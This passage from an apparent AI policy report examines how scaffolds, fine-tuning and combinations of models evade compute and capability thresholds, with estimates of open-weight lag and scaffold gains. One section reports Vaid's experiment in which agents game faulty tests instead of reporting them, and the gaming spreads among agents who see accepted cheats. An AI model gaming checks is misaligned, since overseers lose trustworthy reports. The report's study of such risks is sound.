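A scaffold that takes little compute to build would never meet the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act's rules on systemic risk begin, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), running it takes about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion per token. Training it takes about six per parameter, or 600 billion per token.

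| What the firm does | Operations | Share of the amount that makes it a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a scaffold | No training | 0% |
| Tests the scaffold on a billion tokens, if run-time computing counted | 2 × 10^20 | 0.006% |
| Fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | 0.002% |
| Spends 1% of the original compute on fine-tuning | 10^23 | 3% |

Even if regulators counted the computing used to run the model, a firm would have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $167 million. The scaffold in the earlier example took a model past the level of concern without any training, so it would have counted as zero under the Commission's test.

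The test measures how much a firm puts into a modification, but small inputs can have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A relative test also becomes more lenient as models grow. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, one third is 3.3 × 10^25. A firm could modify that model using three times the compute that would place a newly trained model under the systemic-risk rules, and still not become a provider.

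The Commission had good reasons for a high compute threshold. Modifiers can measure their own compute fairly easily, and the threshold spares thousands of firms that adapt models for customer service or translation from duties written for the largest developers. It is a sensible way to decide who has in effect made a new model, but it was never suited to finding dangerous combinations, so Europe still relies on the original developer to learn of them and reassess its model.

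### Regulating downstream developers directly

Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer more broadly than the Commission does, as anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by adding something outside it, such as a scaffold. They compare three policies: regulating these firms directly, making the original developer control what those firms do, and relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law.

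Direct regulation lets an authority act against the firm that created the risk, without waiting for the model's developer to intervene. Well-meaning firms also learn what authorities expect of them. Even a light registration requirement would help regulators see who is building what and decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

Rules aimed only at the original developers would keep the number of regulated companies small, and limit it to the ones with the most money and expertise. But a developer can't foresee every modification. If it is liable for all of them, it may forbid useful ones or keep extensive records of what customers do. Developers could also evade such rules. Williams and colleagues give the example of a company that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data the parent isn't allowed to use.

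The main objection to direct regulation is the number of firms. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. A regulator that inspected 100 of them a year would take 180 years to visit them all. Some firms would comply anyway, but others would not, because they would think an inspection unlikely. Inspectors and safety specialists are also scarce, and if thousands of firms had to write safety cases, many would probably be poor.

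Evidence of harm was also thin. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a particular modification was responsible. Anthropic's later investigations found attackers using public software built around its models, which shows that combining models with other software contributes to misuse. But people who write attack software won't register with a regulator. Duties of this kind therefore affect honest firms, and the case for them depends on other people misusing those firms' products.

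Negligence law avoids the problem of numbers because it applies only after someone has suffered harm. It can also cover dangers that no legislator thought of. But victims would struggle to prove what a firm did wrong inside a complicated product, and courts develop new doctrine slowly. Compensation is also a poor substitute for preventing the most severe harms.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and, wherever governments regulate original developers, a duty on those developers to consider modifications. They would reserve direct regulation for a small group of firms. In their sketch, a firm is covered only if it modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly alters the safeguards significantly or has other reason to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. Signs of such risk include a warning from the original developer, much better performance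 on tasks in dangerous fields, and heavy use of compute. A covered firm would register and then show either that its changes left the original safety case intact or that it had dealt with the added risk.

This test suits composition better than the Commission's, because a scaffold that greatly improves a model's performance can meet it without any training. But the result depends on what the firm knows. A start-up that evaluates its laboratory assistant and finds a dangerous improvement has reason to believe the risk has grown and must register, while a competitor that never evaluates the same product has a better excuse for not registering.

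A regulator could remove that incentive by tying the first duty to a fact that anyone can check. For example, it could require every firm that connects a regulated model to equipment for making DNA to run a short standard test, and impose the full requirements only on firms with worrying results. The list of such equipment would need regular revision and would miss combinations nobody had thought to include, but this approach would still catch more than a rule that applies only once a firm suspects a problem.

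### Small firms and dependent competitors

Testing requirements burden small firms far more than large ones. Suppose a start-up has five engineers, who together work 1,250 days a year. If a full evaluation occupies three of them for 20 days, it takes almost 5% of the firm's engineering time. If the firm adds an important tool every quarter and has to repeat the evaluation each time, the share rises to 19%. For a company with 5,000 engineers, the same four evaluations would take about 0.02%. Strict testing duties could therefore leave the market to the largest companies, including the model developers themselves.

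Money for access doesn't solve this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services. That helps a small water company use a strong model, but a start-up that sells a new combination needs a ready-made test and someone qualified to interpret the result.

The model's developer could supply both, since it already has the tests and the specialists. But the developer may also compete with the start-up, as OpenAI does with anyone who sells a coding agent, and it could refuse consent, delay it or copy the design. The addendum lets OpenAI suspend a customer whenever it considers this necessary for the safety of its services or "its business". Developers also use their terms to protect themselves commercially. An older OpenAI contract, from 2024, barred most customers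 from using the model's output to develop competing models.

This is a reason to separate the two roles, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has abused its safety terms. An independent laboratory or a government institute could test the start-up's product and send the developer only the result and any changes the start-up had to make. A developer that suspended a partner on safety grounds could be required to give a regulator written reasons. Emergency suspensions should still take effect immediately, because waiting weeks for an appeal would defeat their purpose.

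Weak enforcement affects contracts as much as laws. A customer can lie on an application form, and an attacker can use a stolen key. Vetting still makes misuse slower and riskier, and it works better with 100 partners than with thousands. Developers should be careful about treating vetting as proof that only approved people can use a capability, especially when those people sell products to others.

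### How long the conditions last

Any condition on a hosted model becomes less effective once people can download an equally capable one. Developers can attach licence terms to open-weight models, but these restrain only people who fear a lawsuit, and some licences impose few restrictions. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use.

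The conditions on the strongest hosted models therefore last roughly as long as open-weight models trail them. Several groups estimated that lag in 2026.

The most recent estimate comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew because the count continues after release.

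| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months for the best model, 6 for the best American one |

The protection may last longer for dangerous work than the general estimates suggest. Epoch AI's October estimate of the cybersecurity gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is longer than either general estimate for the best open-weight models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

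Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that developers keep private, and a model restricted to vetted partners may be stronger than anything on general sale. In that case, the conditions on its use would stay effective for longer than his figures suggest. But if Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, Kimi matched a restricted model's general ability within about two months, though not necessarily its skill at attacking software.

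Open-weight models also come with weaker safeguards than the hosted models they replace. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working attacks. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks that could have harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

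GLM-5.3 can already do some of the work for which OpenAI vets its customers. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, researchers gave the model security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who can rent enough computers can repeat this without being vetted.

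A head start of a few months can still be valuable, because defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Daybreak and Glasswing both give defenders early access for this purpose. The benefit is smaller in biology, where defenders can't repair anything comparable in six months. The delay helps there only if governments and laboratories use it to strengthen other barriers, such as checks on who can order DNA.

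The availability of open-weight models matters less when the partner supplies the dangerous part of a combination. A beginner who needs a biotechnology company's private data and automated laboratory can't get them by downloading a model. Conditions on that company remain useful however strong open-weight models become. But they can't depend on its contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, because the company could switch to an open-weight model and keep the rest of its product.

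The best argument for putting some duties in law is that a legal duty to test a laboratory product before selling it would apply whichever model the company used, while a contractual duty would end when the company changed supplier. The law would have to be drafted carefully to achieve this. Under the sketch by Williams and colleagues, a company has duties only if it started from a model that is already regulated. A company that built its product from several smaller models, all below the regulatory threshold, would have none, however capable the product was.

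## When no single model crosses the threshold

Better testing of each model may not show whether a product built from several small models crosses a capability threshold. Some researchers therefore argue that the single model is the wrong thing to assess.

The argument rests on three premises. A combination of models can have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone. Each model can then pass its own release test. No one is responsible for the combination, because each developer answers only for its own model, and whoever combines the models may have developed none of them. If all three premises are true, every company could fully follow its threshold policy without anyone assessing the danger.

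### Three models and a three-step task

Suppose that an attack takes three steps and that a failure at any step ends it. Three companies have each released a model that completes one of the steps 90% of the time and the other two only 5% of the time. Each model is good at a different step. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the attacker's chances are:

| What the attacker uses | Chance of completing all three steps |
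|---|---|
| Any one model | 0.2% |
| Any two models | 4% |
| All three models | 73% |

Every developer in this invented case would release its model without extra safeguards. A safety margin would not help, because an alarm low enough to catch these models would have to be set at about 0.2%, and almost any model would trigger it. Testing the models in pairs would not help either, since 4% is far below even the cautious alarm of 29% in the earlier example.

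The 73% success rate depends on the attacker knowing which model to use for each step. An attacker who picked a model at random each time would succeed less than 4% of the time. Work can also go wrong as it passes from one model to the next. If each of the two handovers failed 10% of the time, the rate would drop to 59%.

Testers could still see a warning sign. OpenAI tests its models separately on five stages of making a biological threat, and a developer that did the same here would find that its model was very good at one step. If all three developers sent their step-by-step results to the same government institute, its staff could see that the models together cover the whole task. This would require the developers to divide the task the same way and disclose results they might prefer to keep secret.

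In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a thought experiment in which one company has two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks non-public data about biological threats, and the other is a much weaker model that has some of that data. Together they could pose serious risks that neither poses alone. Researchers have also found that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe by itself.

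### What combined models have achieved

The attacker in the example needed to know which model was good at what, and companies now sell software that works this out. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Sakana AI, 2026) describes a commercial system whose stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, is a language model trained to direct other language models. For each request, it writes a plan of up to five steps that specifies the task for each step, the model that will do it, and the earlier results that model can see. The models it directs include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

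Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra by trial and reward. A plan earned 1 point if it led to a correct answer, half a point if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and nothing if it was unreadable. The company also hides each model's work on a task from the others unless the plan allows them to see it, because later models that see earlier work tend to follow the first one's approach and contribute little of their own.

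| Benchmark | Best of the three models alone | Fugu-Ultra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 88.5 | 93.2 | +4.7 |
| SWE Bench Pro (software engineering) | 69.2 | 73.7 | +4.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 78.2 | 82.1 | +3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.3 | 95.5 | +1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 49.8 | 50.0 | +0.2 |
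| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 94.8 | 93.6 | −1.2 |

Across the eleven benchmarks in Sakana AI's comparison, Fugu-Ultra beat the best single model on seven, tied on one and lost on three, with an average gain of 1.5 points. Some of the smaller differences may come from different testing methods, because Sakana AI used other developers' published scores where it could. Fugu-Ultra can also call several models for one question, so part of the gain may come from extra computing rather than the variety of models.

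The gains on longer projects were uneven. Sakana AI had models write programs to work out the reading order of scattered characters in 25 classical Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776 and the best single model scored 0.642, where 1 is a perfect match. In a machine-learning research task, Fugu-Ultra's lead over the best single model was smaller than the variation between runs.

One of Sakana AI's case studies resembles the three-step example. In a codebreaking problem from Terminal Bench, Fugu-Ultra had Claude Opus 4.8 write a first attack on a cipher, then had GPT-5.5 work out the underlying mathematics from scratch. The models divided the work according to their strengths, but the case does not show that either would have failed alone.

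*SciOrch* (2026) reports a similar gain when a much weaker model, with 8 billion parameters, directs the others. By itself, this model scored 27.5% on difficult science questions that included images. When it directed a group of frontier models, it averaged 56.7%, compared with 52.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them. Spending more on a single model did not produce a similar gain. Sampling GPT-5.4 repeatedly raised its score by 0.4 points at 5.9 times the cost, and a debate format lowered it by 2.1 points at 3.2 times the cost.

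A model that small could easily fall outside rules based on training compute. A developer would have to train it on about 200 trillion tokens to reach the level at which Europe's rules on systemic risk begin to apply.

Much larger gains are possible in principle. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that always sending each prompt to the best of 21 models would reduce errors by an average of 54% across 16 benchmarks, compared with the best single model, at the same cost. This is an upper limit because it assumes perfect knowledge of which model will succeed.

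Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that it is hard to know which model to pick for each question. Let β be the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A system that picks one of the models' finished answers can never score above 1 − β. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and β was 3.3%, so even a perfect chooser could gain only 4.4 points. Chen tested four routers, which are programs that send each question to one model. The best router captured about 9% of the possible gain, which could have been chance. Another router, a language model that Chen asked to pick the best model for each question, picked the same one every time.

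Chen's ceiling applies to routing and voting but not to dividing a task into steps. In the three-model example, the chance that at least one model completes the whole task alone is only 0.7%, so choosing among finished attempts can't succeed more often than that. Dividing the steps among the models raises the success rate to 73%. Chen's results are good evidence that voting and routing add little, but much weaker evidence about dividing tasks, which is the kind of combination that matters most for thresholds.

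All these scores concern programming, science and general reasoning, and gains there may not carry over to making weapons. OpenAI's biology tests of Astra are more relevant to that danger. Astra fell short of the alarm levels, even with help from specialised biological models.

Combining models could also weaken restrictions on the strongest ones. Sakana AI found that Fugu-Ultra, which combines several models, outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions without using either. The company's announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* reports that Sakana AI cites the controls on the two Anthropic models as a reason to combine others. However, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which the science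 questions do not measure.

### Agents that cheat after seeing others cheat

A group can also change how its members behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

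In Vaid's experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected gave limited protection. After an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

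These results are about how the agents behaved, since they gained no new dangerous ability. At most, they learned a method from the record, and Vaid's comparisons suggest that the "accepted" label mainly served as permission. The study is therefore no evidence that a group of models can cross a capability threshold that none of its members can cross alone. It matters once a model has crossed one, because the developer may then rely partly on the model following rules, and tests on a lone agent may overstate how reliably it does so.

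The effect also did not require a team. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 44% cheated without seeing anyone else's work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

A developer could run much of this test on its own model before release. In many of the experiments, Vaid planted the record and watched how one live agent reacted, so a tester would not have to build a large network or obtain a competitor's model. Vaid recommends that evaluations of frontier models let agents see the graded work of others.

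### Who answers for a combination

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) refers to a "problem of many hands", the difficulty of tracing who is accountable for what a large system of AI agents does. In the three-model example, each developer could truthfully say that its model had supplied one step. The attacker who joined the models is to blame for the attack, but nobody had a duty to look for the danger beforehand.

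Corporate law offers a partial answer. Courts can hold a firm liable as a single body without deciding how much each employee contributed, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest developing something similar for groups of agents. This would suit a product like Fugu, which has an owner, but would be much less useful when someone combines three companies' models for one afternoon.

The European Commission's Code already spreads responsibility more widely than the argument implies. Its safety chapter applies to model providers, not AI systems, but it requires them to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system around the model, the software that people may build it into and the computing available when it runs. Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of risk that developers must consider, including a model's interactions with other models and its access to tools, "including other AI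 models/systems". A separate list of harmful tendencies includes colluding with other models and failing to coordinate with them.

Under that wording, each developer in the example should treat the other two models as tools that its own model might use, so all three companies would have reason to examine the combination. But under the Code, they only have to consider such sources of risk when identifying what could go wrong. The Code does not list the combinations they must test, and each developer could decide that it had no reason to foresee this one.

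The Code's definition of "model" also does not cover a combination of models. The word can refer to all the versions of a model that together create its risk, including versions with different tools, so a developer cannot assess only its safest version. But these are all versions of one model, so three companies' models working together do not count as a single model. If all three are too small to count as models with systemic risk, the safety chapter does not apply to any of them.

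Joint testing is also difficult in practice because a developer normally has only the public versions of its competitors' models, though it can use a version of its own that almost never refuses. If a competitor's model refuses its step, the test understates what the models could do together without refusals. A government institute with special access to all three would get a more accurate result.

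Anthropic now puts more weight on risks beyond its own models. It writes in its current policy that, from society's perspective, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic means that the overall danger depends on what many developers do, so the world may be no safer if one company pauses while less careful competitors continue. That is a reason to coordinate standards across the industry, but it does not commit Anthropic to testing its models together with other companies' models.

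### Assessing systems, companies and networks

The simplest alternative is to keep the capability threshold and apply it to the finished system. Whoever sells a group of models as one product would test the group and add safeguards if it crossed the threshold. Sakana AI would test Fugu, and OpenAI would still test GPT-5.5. Deciding when a system has become a new one is difficult because Sakana AI can add new models to Fugu as developers release them, and customers can exclude models they don't want. A practical rule might require a new test only when the seller adds a model, since removing one is unlikely to add a dangerous ability.

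A system without an owner needs a different test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for "collective capability signatures", cases where a network of agents routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. The proposal is meant for recognising artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, but the same approach could apply to a single dangerous ability. If ability grows gradually, there may be no clear moment when the network crosses a threshold, so they would also monitor how fast its ability is growing.

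Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying. It might also have to disclose major decisions likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether it was releasing a model or building an existing one into something new. These rules would apply without anyone having to decide whether a combination counted as a new model.

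The $1 billion rule covers a developer regardless of what its tests find, so it gives the developer no reason to avoid testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from basic disclosure to the kind of supervision nuclear plants receive.

This approach fits their example of two models inside one company very well but fits the three-company example badly. The spending rule might cover all three developers, but each would report only on its own activities, and the firm that joined the models might spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many models behind the frontier.

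Tomašev and colleagues focus on the connections between agents. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another. Their proposal has four layers of protection:

- A controlled market would separate agents from the open internet, tie each one to a legal owner and slow or stop activity when risk indicators rise.
- Every agent would have to meet basic safety standards before entering, including a reliable way to shut it down.
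- Human overseers and automated monitors would look for sudden jumps in what groups can do.
- Laws, insurance and international standards would assign liability and limit concentrations of power.

The layers would allow someone to intervene even if every agent had passed its own test. If a better way of organising agents suddenly raised a group's success rate, the market could quarantine the group or cut its computing resources. But the design protects only against agents inside the market, so it would not stop an attacker who downloads three open-weight models and connects them on a private machine. Tomašev and colleagues also state that their framework is for large future networks, not for how people use agents today.

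Society-wide defences do not depend on knowing who combined what. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan would support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including the use of frontier models for defence. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share the recommendations with policymakers.

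Detecting an outbreak early helps a hospital whether the attacker used one model, three or none. But such defences take a long time to build and don't help a developer decide whether to release the model it has just finished, so they work better alongside thresholds than in place of them.

### Why the single model may still be the best unit

In the measured combinations, one model supplied most of the ability. Gemini 3 Pro alone reached 93% of the score that *SciOrch* obtained with a group of models. A ten-point safety margin, as in the earlier example, would have covered every gain in Sakana AI's benchmark comparison, but not the lead of more than 13 points, on a 100-point scale, in the result on Japanese letters. Small gains can build up over a long task. If the two GPQA scores were success rates for each step of a ten-step task, the chance of finishing would rise from 56% to 63%.

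A more realistic version of the three-step example strengthens the case for testing single models. Suppose one frontier model completes two of the steps 90% of the time and the last one 40% of the time. Alone, it finishes the task 32% of the time. Adding a specialised model that does the last step 90% of the time would raise this to 73%. The danger still comes from the combination, but a developer whose alarm was set at 29% would have flagged the frontier model before release.

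Safeguards on one model can also protect against a group of models. In the original example, if the developer of any one model blocked the step that its model was good at, the attacker's chance would fall from 73% to 4%. The group may therefore be the right thing to measure even though a single developer is in the best position to act. But that developer needs to know that its model can do a step the others do poorly, and the safeguard works only until the attacker finds a substitute.

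Models are also easier for regulators to find than systems. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that training compute tracks capability closely, is fairly easy to measure, and identifies expensive models, so small developers avoid the rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that the need for ever more compute made frontier development relatively visible, predictable and concentrated. The experts who led the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

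This advantage is shrinking. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by a proposed Californian law. The European drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models may exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years. These are problems with using compute to decide which models to test, and a developer can still apply a capability threshold to a small model.

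Systems far outnumber models. If 50 models were worth testing and each full evaluation took 20 business days, four teams could test them all in a year. Those models form 19,600 possible groups of three, and testing every group in a year would take more than 1,500 teams. An evaluator could instead give one program like Fugu-Ultra access to all 50 models and measure its best result. The program might miss a better combination, so its result would be a lower limit on what the models can do together.

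### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would compare a mixed group of models with several copies of its best member, using the same scaffold and computing budget. Both would attempt tests of dangerous abilities, with refusals removed. The gain from combining different models is then:

gain = score of the mixed group − best score from copies of any one member

If this gain were usually smaller than the safety margins that developers leave, testing single models would be enough for most combinations. Developers and governments would have to test groups too if mixed groups often crossed a threshold that every member stayed well below. Sakana AI's comparison does not show which is true, because the single models did not have the same arrangement of steps and calls as the group. Chen made a closer comparison on ordinary benchmarks and found that, when the models were about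 equally good, a varied group did better than one whose members made similar errors.

Testers should also record which steps each model fails, because combining models helps only if they fail at different steps. Some of Chen's evidence suggests that models' weaknesses overlap. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as would be expected from the similarity between pairs of models. If the same were true of the hardest steps in an attack, adding more models would help the attacker little. But 17 problems are few to base this on, and mathematics may be a poor guide to laboratory work.

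Chen also proves that comparing models two at a time cannot reveal how often a larger group will fail together. Evaluators therefore have to test the group itself or compare all its members' results on the same tasks.

Investigations of real misuse could provide more evidence if they recorded whether the attacker needed more than one model. OpenAI has found operators who planned with ChatGPT and then turned to other models, but people may switch because of price, habit or a refusal. To find out whether the attacker needed several models, an investigator could give the same job to each one alone, with its refusals removed. If one model could do the whole job, a threshold for that model would have been the right way to catch the danger. If none could, the case would be much stronger evidence for testing models in combination than any of the benchmark results.

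## How much third parties add to a model and whether it can be forecast

Before asking whether groups of models need their own tests, a developer needs to know how much scaffolds, tools, extra computing power and new data add to a single model. A safety margin set before release is enough if these additions usually raise a score by a few points or by a predictable amount, but not if they sometimes raise it by thirty points within days. Researchers have measured many such gains since 2023, mostly on programming, research and puzzle tests, and the results range from no improvement to an almost perfect score.

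### Gains expressed as training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge quiz are not the same amount of ability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts the gain from an addition to a model into a common unit. This unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the addition.

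To calculate the compute-equivalent gain from a tool or technique, a researcher measures the score that a model trained with compute C gets with it. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute a model of the same family would need to reach that score unaided. The gain is C′/C. Toolformer, for example, was a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

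Davidson and colleagues sorted the additions into five types.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer's calculator and search engine | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on some benchmarks | None | 10 times |
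| Scaffolding | An agent that tries actions, reviews failures and searches for better ones | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Choosing between solutions | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on solutions the model wrote and a computer checked | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The gains were narrow. Toolformer did no better at translation even though it had a translation tool. Adding a searchable text collection to another model produced a gain of 43 on one set of texts and almost none on two others.

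These figures may overstate the typical gain. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments themselves. Researchers seldom publish techniques that fail, and they tend to choose tests on which their technique does well. They are also more likely to report a comparison with a larger model when it makes the technique look good. Some of the larger models were easier to match because their developers had trained them on too little data for their size. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was much smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it using newer models.

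A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular test. One estimate for a mathematics benchmark was 1,200,000, which Davidson and colleagues thought implausible. But many of their figures are lower bounds, because a small model with the addition beat the largest unaided model available for comparison.

The survey is now mainly useful as history. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning, web search and code execution into the models they release, and they test the models with these features, so a third party can't add the same gain again.

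### When two gains exceed a tenfold margin

Suppose a developer leaves a tenfold margin, releasing a model without extra safeguards only if a similar model trained with ten times the compute would still be below the capability threshold. After the release, one company publishes a tool and another publishes a scaffold, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 4, which is well within the margin.

If the gains multiply, a user who installs both the tool and the scaffold gets a gain of 16, which puts the model over the threshold. If the two correct exactly the same errors, the user gets no more than 4. Let v be the share of the scaffold's gain, on a logarithmic scale, that the tool has already supplied. The combined gain is then 4 × 4^(1 − v).

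| Share of the scaffold's gain that overlaps | Combined gain | Within the tenfold margin? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | No |
| One quarter | 11.3 | No |
| One half | 8 | Yes |
| All | 4 | Yes |

The margin holds if at least 34% of the scaffold's gain overlaps with the tool's. The developer would not learn the actual overlap by measuring the tool and the scaffold separately.

Davidson and colleagues suspected that the gain from combining techniques falls well short of the product of their separate gains, but found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together. Their own examples are mixed. Fine-tuning a model on scientific text produced an estimated gain of 5 on each of two benchmarks. Letting the model also answer many times and submit its most common answer raised the gain to 6 on one benchmark and 12 on the other. The developers of AlphaCode, a programming model, added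 six techniques one after another and raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two techniques accounted for almost all of the increase, and three slightly lowered the score.

A more recent experiment also points to overlap. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Better file tools added 4.6 points to the score of Qwen3.7-Max, an open-weight Chinese model, and specialised helper agents added 5.9. A scaffold with both, plus four other components, added 7.4 points, less than the 10.5 that the two separate gains add up to. Overlap probably explains only part of the shortfall, because two of the other components lowered the score when tested alone.

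### One model under different scaffolds

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's effect is to keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold. Hu and colleagues did this for ten open-weight models, comparing a minimal scaffold with a full coding product called OpenCode. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general tasks that involve web research and reading files. *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, checks scaffolds built by third parties on puzzles it keeps private.

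| Model and test | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold | Share of failures removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 33.7% | 34.3% | 1% | 37% less text for the model to read |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ProgramBench | 42.9% | 50.3% | 13% | 16% more text for the model to read |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | 33% | From $0.81 to $31 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 42.2% | 77.8% | 62% | From $169 to $87 for the whole test |
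| Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2 | 56% | 84% | 64% | $0.52 to $1.20 per correct answer across Anthropic's models |

The two gains that Hu and colleagues measured would fit within the ten-point margin of the earlier ten-step example, but the gains on ARC-AGI-2, CORE-Bench and GAIA would be too large. If the CORE-Bench scores were pass rates on those ten-step tasks, the stronger scaffold would have repaired about 70% of the errors in individual steps. The developer would have to set its alarm at about 12% to allow for a gain of that size. The largest gain for Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench, to 52.3% with Anthropic's Claude Code, corresponds to repairing about 23% of the errors, which the alarm at 45% allows for.

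Other coding studies also found that scaffolds had small effects on scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which tasks an agent solved, and the choice between three models explained 2.7%. Differences between the tasks explained 32%, leaving about 65% unexplained by these three factors.

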